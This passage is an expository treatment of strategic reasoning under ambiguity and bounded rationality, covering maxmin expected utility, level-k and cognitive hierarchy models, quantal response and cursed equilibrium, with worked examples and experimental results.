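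In version A of the project, where one success is enough, both of Ana's acts are worth least if Ben works with probability 0.75. Working is then worth 4.8 and idling 4.5, so she works. If she had used the midpoint of the range, 0.85, she would have idled. The table shows the rule's results for all four cases that shared a threshold of 5/6. The pond and the arms race use a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

| Case | Lowest value of acting | Lowest value of not acting | Choice at the midpoint | Maxmin choice |
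|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, version A | 4.8 | 4.5 | Idle | Work |
| Project, version B | −0.3 | 0 | Work | Idle |
| Fishing pond | −0.4 | 0 | Fish | Stay away |
| Arms race | −5.9 | −6.3 | Stay unarmed | Arm |

The two actions' lowest values can come from different probabilities. In the arms race, both come from 0.9, but at the pond only the value of fishing depends on what Ben does.

Von Neumann's older maximin rule compares each action's worst payoff, without using probabilities. It suits games in which the opponent gains whatever the player loses, and so has a reason to cause the worst payoff. In the table, it makes the same choices as maxmin expected utility, but evidence about how likely Ben is to work does not affect it. If Ana found two of the missing records and they showed that Ben had worked, her range would narrow to 0.85 to 0.95. The lowest expected value would then be 5.1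 for idling and 5.04 for working, so she would idle under maxmin expected utility. Under von Neumann's rule she would still work, because her worst payoff is 3 if she works and 0 if she idles.

Leonard Savage discussed another rule, minimax regret, which minimizes the most an agent could lose by choosing the wrong act. With the original range in version A, Ana could lose up to 0.3 by idling, if the probability is 0.75, and up to 0.42 by working, if it is 0.95, so under this rule she should idle. When there are only two acts and one unknown probability, minimax regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, because the gain from acting is linear in the probability.

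### Which way caution moves a choice

When Ben's acting raises Ana's payoff, Ana chooses under the maxmin rule as if he were unlikely to act. This gives her more reason to act if their acts are substitutes, and less if they are complements. When his acting lowers her payoff, she chooses as if he were likely to act, which reverses both effects.

Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, extended this reasoning from single choices to equilibria. They studied symmetric games in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and a total of the others' choices. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, state the result for players who dislike ambiguity:

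| | Positive spillovers | Negative spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | More ambiguity lowers equilibrium actions | More ambiguity raises them |
| Substitutes | More ambiguity raises them | More ambiguity lowers them |

For example, in the group where each member's best response was 2 plus half the others' average effort, everyone chose 4 in equilibrium. Suppose each member gives a weight of 0.2 to the worst case, in which the others do nothing, and 0.8 to the effort she expects. She would choose 3.6 if the others stayed at 4, but they are cautious too, so everyone chooses about 3.3 in the new equilibrium.

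Ambiguity can also make people better off. If each of two Cournot firms gives a weight of 0.2 to the possibility that its rival will produce 1/2, each produces about 0.321 instead of 1/3. The price rises, and each firm's profit increases from 0.111 to 0.115. Eichberger and Kelsey similarly found that ambiguity can reduce free-riding on a public good, because donors give more when they fear that others will give little.

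Because some people respond to ambiguity with optimism, *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) lets players weigh the best case as well as the worst. In version A, if Ana splits all the weight between the lowest and highest expected values, she works only if the lowest gets more than about 58%. In games of complements with positive spillovers, more pessimism lowers both the highest and lowest equilibria, and more optimism raises them. For substitutes, Eichberger and Kelsey could prove a general result only for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games.

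Under the maxmin rule, a payoff that doesn't depend on Ana's own act can still change her choice. Suppose Ben brings her a lunch worth 8 whenever he fishes, whether or not she does. If Ana used a single probability that Ben fishes, the lunch would add the same amount to the expected value of both her acts and wouldn't affect her choice. But if she uses a range of 0.7 to 0.9, the worst case for both acts is now 0.7, where she is least likely to get lunch. The lowest expected value is 6.4 for fishing and 5.6 for staying away, so she fishes, whereas without the lunch she would stay away.

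### Equilibrium when beliefs are ambiguous

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's belief about the others is correct, so a definition of equilibrium under ambiguity has to specify what counts as a correct belief. *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) gives such a definition for two players, using weights that need not add up to 1. Ana might give a weight of 0.8 to Ben working and 0 to his idling, leaving 0.2 unassigned. For each of her acts, she puts the unassigned weight on the worst payoff. This is equivalent to using the maxmin rule with a probability between 0.8 and 1 that Ben works.

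The support of her belief is a smallest set of Ben's acts such that her belief puts no weight on the acts outside it. In this example, the support contains only working. The beliefs are in equilibrium if every act in the support of each player's belief is a best response for the other player, given that other player's own belief.

If Ana and Ben both hold this belief in version A, working has a lowest value of 4.92 and idling has a lowest value of 4.8, so both work. Each expects the other to work, though without full confidence, and each is right. Their beliefs are therefore an equilibrium, even though both working is not a Nash equilibrium. In version B, the same belief gives working a lowest value of −0.12, so both working is not an equilibrium. It would be one only if the unassigned weight were at most 1/6. Both idling is an equilibrium at any level of ambiguity, and with enough ambiguity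 it is the only one.

Dow and Werlang proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists for any degree of aversion to uncertainty. They also showed that players may choose cautious acts that are not rationalizable, and that backward induction can fail in a prisoner's dilemma played twice.

Koessler and Pahlke ask what someone could achieve by controlling the feedback players get about past play. The players know only what they learn from this feedback and assume the worst about the rest. Withholding information then raises contributions to a public good when contributions are substitutes and lowers them when they are complements. In the volunteer's dilemma, the right feedback can ensure that exactly one chosen person volunteers. For example, an organiser could tell one member nothing about the others, so that she fears nobody will help, and tell everyone else that people in her position always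 volunteer.

In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) explains why large groups in experiments almost always have a volunteer by assuming that some members are cautious. These members follow the maximin rule, and they always volunteer because their worst payoff is higher if they do. The other members maximise expected value and rely on the cautious ones to some extent. If the cost of volunteering is 0.1 of the benefit and one member in five follows maximin, Guha calculates that the chance that nobody volunteers rises from about 0.01 in pairs to 0.03 in groups of four, then drops to zero in groups of five or more.

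The drop to zero depends on assuming that if one in five people is a maximin player, any group of five includes one. If each member independently has a 1/5 chance of being a maximin player, about a third of such groups have none. In small groups, the other members then volunteer less, which exactly cancels the effect of the maximin players, so the chance of having no volunteer is the same as in Diekmann's model. That chance rises with group size to about 0.08 in groups of 11. In larger groups, the other members stop volunteering, and the chance falls to about 0.01 in groups of 20. Guha's main conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form. It also fits Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, in which about a fifth of subjects volunteered in all the larger groups, though any fixed share of people who volunteer for some other reason would produce the same pattern.

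### A grandmother and a game theorist

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper tried to vary ambiguity by changing the opponent. In Bonn, 54 subjects, nearly all students, played 12 games with three acts each and got no feedback between games. A third chose twice in every game, once against an 84-year-old grandmother and once against a professor of game theory. Both were real people who had made their choices in advance. The other subjects faced only the grandmother or one another.

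Among subjects who faced both opponents, 72% said they could predict the game theorist better. Asked how certain they were of each opponent's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 5, they gave averages of 3.3 for the game theorist and 1.6 for the grandmother. They also chose the cautious act more often against the grandmother:

| Type of game | Against the grandmother | Against the game theorist |
|---|---|---|
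| Complements, one equilibrium | 36% | 21% |
| Substitutes, one equilibrium | 28% | 18% |
| Complements, several equilibria | 55% | 33% |

These differences were in the predicted direction, but with 18 subjects none was significant at the 5% level. Subjects who faced only the grandmother behaved much like those who faced other students.

The experimenters also varied the payoffs. In one set of games, the cautious act paid about 25, 71, 86 or 97 for certain, while the Nash equilibrium act paid about 100 or nothing. Subjects generally chose the cautious act more often as its payoff rose. This shows that they doubted their predictions, but not that they lacked a single probability, since a subject who thought the chance of getting the 100 was 0.8 would also have switched when the safe payoff rose from 71 to 86.

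### A safe option in a coordination game

In *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, Kelsey and le Roux (2014) gave one player a safe option. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left, middle or right. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| Bottom | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

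Suppose the safe payoff *x* is 200. Right then always beats middle for the column player. Once the row player rules out middle, bottom always beats top, so the column player should choose left and get 300. But if he gives top a weight of more than 1/3 in the worst case, left is worth less than 200 to him, and he chooses right.

The 80 subjects, in Delhi and Exeter, played the game with six values of *x*. Among column players, 30% chose right when *x* was 60, 73% when it was 120, and 98% when it was 260. Right is not part of a pure Nash equilibrium at any of the six values. But row players split about evenly between top and bottom, so left was worth only about 150 on average, and right was the best response to their actual behaviour whenever *x* was 170 or more. At 120, column players who chose right gave up about 30 on average for safety, which ordinary dislike of risk could explain. Kelsey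 and le Roux suggest repeating the game against a computer that chooses top with a known probability, which would help to separate dislike of risk from dislike of unknown probabilities.

Between games, the same subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. When all colours paid 100, 57 subjects chose red, the only colour with a known probability. When red paid 95, 29 of those 57 switched to another colour. Choosing red had almost no correlation with choosing the safe option in the game. *Strategic substitutes, complements and ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) reports a related experiment in which subjects played against local and foreign opponents. It describes them as ambiguity-loving when deciding alone and ambiguity-averse in games. An urn test is therefore a poor guide to how cautious someone will be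 when the uncertainty is about other people's choices.

A 2011 experiment by Di Mauro and Castro, summarised by Kelsey and le Roux, provides better evidence for the theory. Subjects contributed to a public good alongside a simulated partner, which ruled out altruism towards the partner. They gave significantly more when the partner's behaviour was ambiguous than when they faced ordinary risk, as the theory predicts for substitutes with positive spillovers.

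### The case for a single probability

A Bayesian, who thinks an agent should always have a single probability, would tell Ana to estimate the missing records. Ben worked on 15 of the 16 projects with records. If the records for the other four are missing by chance, her best estimate of the probability that Ben will work is about 0.94, so she should idle in version A and work in version B. The maxmin rule gives the opposite advice because it treats the least favourable way of filling the gaps as if it were true.

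This objection is strong if the records are missing by chance. It is weaker if, for example, Ben keeps the records himself and may leave out the projects on which he idled. Ana could still assign a probability to his leaving them out, but she may have little basis for the number.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a partial reconciliation by distinguishing two tests. A choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If Ben's probability of working is between 0.2 and 0.8, working in version A passes both tests. With Ana's range of 0.75 to 0.95, working passes only the second test, so a Bayesian could reject her choice without misreading the evidence.

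The maxmin rule can also make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Before a ball is drawn from the urn with 30 red balls, Ana prefers a bet that pays 100 on blue or yellow, worth about 67, to one that pays 100 on red or yellow, which may be worth only 33. Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every probability in her set. The first bet now pays only on blue and may be worth nothing, while the second pays only on red and is worth at least 33, so she now prefers the second. If she instead learns that the ball is yellow, both bets pay 100. She therefore prefers the first bet beforehand even though she will like the second at least as much whichever she learns.

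Defenders of the rule can reply that Ana can foresee the switch and either commit to the first bet or choose in advance knowing she will switch. But she might then pay not to hear about the ball, whereas a person with a single probability would never pay to avoid free information about an urn.

In games, a Bayesian can also object, as Harsanyi did, that the agent neglects her reasons to expect rational play. When *x* is 200, the column player can work out that a rational row player will choose bottom, but she ignores this if she chooses the safe option. Dow and Werlang's definition keeps part of this reasoning by requiring the acts in the support to be best responses. But it doesn't determine how much weight players leave unassigned. Kelsey and le Roux first used a value of 0.5 from an earlier study, but that value predicts the safe option only when *x* is above 150. They needed 0.6 to account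 for the 73% who chose it when *x* was 120.

*Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Extensive Games* defends the use of ambiguity in games where players move in turn, on the grounds that a rational player faces genuine uncertainty once an opponent has departed from rational play. Suppose Ana and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma twice, and Ben cooperates in the first round although Ana had predicted by backward induction that he would defect. She now knows that her theory of him was wrong, but she can't use it to predict what he will do next.

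## How people with limited foresight predict one another

Backward induction and repeated elimination assume that people reason through as many steps as a game requires. Most people stop much earlier, so Ana can predict them better if she knows roughly how many steps they take.

In the guessing game, everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If everyone sees this, two-thirds of the average can't exceed 44, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

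In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18. In the first round, their guesses averaged about 37, and nobody guessed 0. The best guess was about 25, so anyone who had followed the argument all the way to 0 would have lost.

Nagel suggests that people start from 50, the average if everyone names a number at random. When the target is two-thirds of the average, the best guess is about 33 if the others average 50, and 22 if the others name 33. Almost half of the subjects named a number close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reasoned more steps ahead. In other sessions the target was half the average, and guesses clustered near 25 and 12.5.

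Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each round. The median guess fell from each round to the next, but people did not start reasoning more steps ahead. The most common guess was still about two steps below a starting point, which was now the previous round's average instead of 50.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning turns this pattern into a general model. A level-0 player does not think about the others at all, and researchers usually assume that she chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players, and so on. If *σₖ₋₁(s)* is the probability that players of level *k* − 1 choose the combination *s*, a level-*k* player chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

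Σₛ σₖ₋₁(s) u(a, s)

In the cognitive hierarchy, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, a player allows for every level below her own. If *f(m)* is the share of level-*m* players in the population, a level-*k* player thinks that their share among the others is

f(m) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

for each *m* below *k*, and zero for the rest. Camerer and colleagues used a Poisson distribution for these shares and found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. About 22% of people are then at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. In the guessing game, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she names 27 instead of 22.

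These models give Ana a definite belief about Ben, which the assumption of common belief in rationality could not do in either version of the project. Here is what each level does if level-0 players work half the time:

| Level | Version A, level-k | Version A, cognitive hierarchy | Version B, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work | Work | Idle |
| 2 | Idle | Work | Idle |
| 3 | Work | Idle | Idle |
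| 4 | Idle | Work | Idle |

In version B, where both attempts must succeed, each level copies the one below because the acts are complements. In version A, where one success is enough, each level in the level-k model does the opposite of the one below. Choices alternate less often in the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-2 player in that model thinks Ben is 80% likely to work, which is below her threshold of 5/6, so she works. Across all levels, 76% of people work in version A and 11% in version B. If Ana believes these figures, she should work in version A and idle in version B.

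The predictions depend on what level-0 players do. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, report that models predict people much better if level 0 is richer than random choice. But a rich enough description of level 0 might include strategic reasoning without anyone noticing, so they propose a test that allows a level-0 rule to score each cell of the payoff table and choose using only those scores. For example, Ana could look for the cell with the highest total payoff for her and Ben. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no rule of this kind can imitate a player who both pursues her own payoff and takes account of other people's incentives.

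### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

People also make mistakes, and they make cheap ones more often than expensive ones. The logit quantal response captures this by giving each act *a* the probability

P(a) = exp(λ EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ EU(b))

where the sum is over all the player's acts *b*. The number *λ* measures how sensitive she is to differences in expected value. At *λ* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *λ* grows she comes closer to always choosing a best response. Suppose *λ* is 1 and Ana is deciding whether to work in version A. If she is sure that Ben will idle, she gains 3 by working and works 95% of the time. If she thinks he is 80% likely to work, she gains only 0.12 and works 53% of the time.

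In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities. Players therefore have correct beliefs but sometimes choose a worse action, while level-k players always choose the best action given beliefs that are usually wrong. If *λ* is 1 for both Ana and Ben in version A, each works with probability 0.66. That probability rises to 0.77 at *λ* = 5 and approaches the mixed equilibrium's 5/6 as *λ* grows.

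In a variant of Matching Pennies, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right. The row player gets 80 at top-left or bottom-right and 40 otherwise. The column player gets 40 when the row player gets 80, and 80 when the row player gets 40. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play this game once and changed only the row player's payoff at top-left.

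| Row player's payoff at top-left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

As in other mixed equilibria, the row player's probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs. These are the same in all three games, so the row player should choose top 50% of the time in each. But row players almost always chose top when it could earn them 320 and almost never when it could earn them only 44. The equilibrium prediction was accurate for them only in the symmetric game, where assuming they chose at random would have been just as accurate.

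Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of the change. If the row player chose top only half the time when it could bring 320, the column player would be indifferent and choose left half the time. Top would then be worth 180 and bottom 60, so the row player would choose top more often. The column player responds by moving towards right, but the row player still chooses top more than half the time. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) found that this model fits a variety of such games very well if it also allows for risk aversion. The estimates of risk aversion were stable across the games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices.

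### Neglecting what other people know

People also often overlook what others' actions reveal about their information. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates that value separately. The company with the highest estimate will probably win, and the highest estimate is probably too high. Bidders who forget this pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

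In 2005, Eyster and Rabin modelled this mistake as cursed equilibrium. A cursed player knows how often the others choose each act and how likely each state of the world is, but she responds as if, given her own information, the others' acts did not depend on the state.

In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) give an example that fits two people considering a new market. The market is good with probability 3/4. Ben knows whether it is good and enters only if it is. Ana does not know. She gets 0 if she stays out and 1 if she and Ben both enter. If she enters alone, she loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one.

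Ana would be alone only in a bad market, so entering is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½ and she should stay out. A cursed player also expects Ben to enter with probability 3/4, but she thinks his choice doesn't depend on the market. She therefore expects to lose an average of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 if he stays out. She values entry at ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼, so she enters.

The same neglect can make a buyer offer too much or too little for a company. Suppose the owner knows its value *v*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company is worth 1.5*v* to the buyer. The owner accepts any offer of at least *v*. If the owner accepts an offer of *b*, the company is worth 0.75*b* to the buyer on average, so every positive offer loses money on average. A cursed buyer thinks the company is worth 75 on average whether or not the owner accepts, and offers 37.5. If *v* lies between 60 and 120,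 the best offer is 120, but a cursed buyer offers only 97.5 because he overlooks that a higher offer attracts better companies. Cohen and Li report that Holt and Sherman produced both kinds of error in a 1994 experiment by changing the range of values.

Cursed equilibrium is awkward because its players know from experience how often others choose each act but do not notice that they are losing money. Experience does seem to help in experiments, though slowly. According to Cohen and Li, the winner's curse fades only among very experienced bidders, and Dyer and colleagues found in 1989 that managers of construction firms did no better in the laboratory than students.

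Cohen and Li therefore drop the assumption that players know these frequencies. Their procedure is similar to the one used to find rationalizable acts, but each round removes the acts that are not a cursed response to any belief about the acts that remain. In games of complements, the highest and lowest surviving acts belong to cursed equilibria, so assuming correct frequencies would not tighten these bounds.

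Cursed players and level-k players can behave alike at first but differ when they reason further. In the market example, a level-2 player realises that Ben enters only good markets, so she stays out. A cursed player enters no matter how many steps of reasoning she takes, because she makes the same mistake at each step.

### What people say they expect

Researchers using any of these models infer beliefs from choices. Some researchers have asked players for their beliefs directly and paid them for accuracy. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of subjects play a game 60 times and forecast the opponent's choice each time. Each player had two possible acts. Subjects chose the best response to their own forecast about three-quarters of the time, whereas random choices would have been the best response half the time. Their forecasts also varied much more from round to round than an average of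 the opponent's past choices would have.

In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), subjects played 14 games with three acts each and got no feedback. They chose the best response to their own stated beliefs only about half the time. Like level-1 players, they acted as if they expected a random opponent, but when they stated their beliefs, they expected the opponent to respond to incentives. They seem to have thought harder about the opponent's payoffs when forecasting than when choosing. If Ben tells Ana that he expects her to idle, she can't be sure that he will act on that belief.

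A much larger data set suggests that most of the difficulty lies in working out a good response. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games where each player chose between two acts. Subjects played 20 games each, against changing opponents and without feedback. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each act, and used its accuracy as a benchmark. A model's "completeness" is its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's improvement.

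Nash equilibrium had a completeness of 22%. A model of level-1 players who make quantal mistakes and dislike risk reached 82%. Zhu and colleagues then built a model of level-2 players in which the size of the players' mistakes, and their beliefs about their opponents' mistakes, depended on the payoff table. It reached 96%. Also letting the mix of levels depend on the game added only one percentage point.

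Variation in people's own mistakes mattered more than variation in how noisy they thought others were. The researchers built an index of complexity from features of the games, such as the number of equilibria and the steps of reasoning required. In a new experiment, people took longer and felt less certain about their choices in games that scored higher on this index, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). Ana therefore can't use a single estimate of Ben's rationality for every game, because he may respond well to a simple payoff table but almost at random to a confusing one.

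### When the naive have more influence

A few people who reason badly can have a large or small effect on a group, depending on how the others respond to them. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, found that naive agents have a larger effect on an economy, relative to their numbers, than sophisticated agents do if people's acts are complements.

The group in which everyone's best effort is 2 plus half the others' average shows why. Everyone chose 4, and a bonus that raised each person's best response by 1 moved the equilibrium to 6. Suppose that half of a large group is naive and still expects an average of 4 after the bonus. These people choose 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The other half correctly predicts the new average, including the effect of the naive. If a sophisticated person chooses *s*, the average is (5 + *s*)/2, so

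s = 3 + 0.5 × (5 + s)/2

which gives *s* ≈ 5.67 and an average of 5.33. The average would be 5 if everyone were naive and 6 if nobody were. With half of each, it is closer to 5, because the sophisticated hold back when they expect the naive to do little.

If efforts are substitutes with a slope of −0.5, the old equilibrium is 1.33 and the new one is 2. Naive people expect too little effort from the others, so they choose too much, 2.33. Sophisticated people partly offset this by choosing 1.93. The average is 2.13, closer to the 2 of a fully sophisticated group than to the 2.33 of a fully naive one.

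If a share *n* of the group is naive and the best response has slope *r*, the error in the average is

n / (1 − (1 − n) r)

times what it would be if everyone were naive. With *n* = 1/2, this is 67% at a slope of 0.5, 40% at −0.5 and 91% at 0.9. At a slope of 0.9, educating half the group would therefore remove only 9% of the error.

*Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* (1997) reports that, in a simple model of an economy, small departures from rational expectations have only small effects by themselves, but complementarity magnifies those effects. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, conclude that a group can end up far from Nash equilibrium or near it, depending on whether its strategic thinkers "mimic or erase" the effects of people who think little about strategy.

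Fehr and Tyran tested this in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008). Subjects set prices in small groups, and an announced change in the money supply then moved the equilibrium price. Groups reached the new equilibrium very quickly when prices were substitutes, but adjusted slowly and lost a lot of money along the way when prices were complements. Subjects' expectations changed more slowly under complements, so even those who understood the change had reason to wait for the others. But subjects also chose prices further from their best responses under complements, so waiting for others can't have been the only cause of the slow adjustment.

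An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* reports how Chen and Gazzale had 324 students play a two-player pricing game for 60 rounds. They varied a penalty for naming different prices, which changed how one player should respond to the other without changing the equilibrium. The table shows how often each player was within one unit of the equilibrium price in the last 20 rounds. The slopes follow from their formula for player 2's best response.

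| Slope of player 2's best response | Player 1 near equilibrium | Player 2 near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| −0.03 | 46% | 61% |
| 0 | 48% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 65% |

The game is supermodular only when the slope is zero or more. Play was much closer to equilibrium there than at −0.5, but there was no jump at zero, and raising the slope above zero brought no significant improvement. At a slope of zero, player 2 has a dominant act and doesn't need to predict player 1. The larger penalty also increased player 2's loss from a mistake by half between the top row and the third. Either change could bring play closer to equilibrium without complementarity.

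The two experiments are therefore compatible. Errors about others matter less when the slope is gentle, whether it is positive or negative, and player 2's slope was only 0.25 in Chen and Gazzale's most complementary treatment. Naive expectations cause long delays when complementarity is strong.

### Entering a market of limited size

Market-entry games show how accurate a group can be when its members' acts are substitutes. In an experiment by Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), groups of 20 people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with a known capacity *c*. Staying out paid 1, and if *m* people entered, each of them got 1 + 2(*c* − *m*). If *c* is 9, any outcome in which eight or nine people enter is an equilibrium, but the rules don't determine which people enter.

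The number of entrants was nevertheless close to capacity, and it rose and fell with it. Daniel Kahneman, who had seen the same result in an earlier experiment, said it looked like magic to a psychologist.

The cognitive hierarchy model offers an explanation that doesn't require people to coordinate. Suppose a large market has room for 30% of the population, and people take 1.5 steps of reasoning on average.

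- Level-0 players enter half the time, which accounts for 11% of the population.
- Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter, so they stay out.
- Level-2 players expect only 0.4 × 50% = 20% to enter, so they all enter. They make up 25% of the population.
- Players at higher levels expect more than 30% to enter, so they stay out.

In total, about 36% enter. If the market has room for 70%, the same calculation gives 64%. Players at each level correct for the errors they expect from players at lower levels, so total entry follows capacity even though no one plays an equilibrium strategy. The remaining errors are in the same direction as those in experiments, where people tend to enter slightly too often when capacity is low and not often enough when it is high.

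Even simple forecasting rules can produce group behavior that resembles a Nash equilibrium. In Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it is not too crowded. Arthur simulated agents who used past attendance to predict the next week's. Zambrano, in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, shows why the pattern of attendance in these simulations resembles that of the game's Nash equilibria.

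People can misjudge their competitors when success depends on skill. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran entry games in which entrants' profits depended on their rank. More people entered when rank was determined by their score on a quiz or puzzle than when it was determined by chance. The difference was largest when subjects had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Many seem to have forgotten that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake like that of a cursed bidder.

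### How many steps to take

In the guessing game, a person who takes five steps from 50 names 6.6, which is further from the winning number of about 25 than the 33 named by someone who takes one step. An agent who wants to win should therefore estimate how many steps the others will take and respond to that, as Kadane and Larkey recommended, even if she could follow the argument all the way to 0.

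A player can also profit when other people depart from equilibrium. In the matching game where top-left paid the row player 320, a column player who expected equilibrium play would have assigned both left and right an expected value of 60. Against the actual row players, right had an expected value of about 78 and left about 42. Most column players chose right, so they seem to have expected the large payoff to attract their opponents.

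Sometimes the number of reasoning steps makes no difference. At the apple stalls, against a competitor who sets prices at random, charging 4 earns 70 on average and charging 5 earns 62.5. Level-1 players therefore charge 4, and so does everyone at a higher level. Ana needs to know how Ben reasons only if her best choice depends on his level.

Knowing what a typical person will do may not be enough when the payoff depends on an average. In one of Nagel's groups, where the target was half the average guess, the median guess in the last round was 0.57. But some people guessed much higher and raised the average to 13.0, so the target was 6.5. A player who expected everyone's guesses to keep falling towards 0 would have guessed too low.

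In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, people paid more attention to an opponent's incentives when they had to state a forecast. As a precaution, Ana could write down her probability that Ben will work before she thinks about her own choice, then compare it with 5/6.
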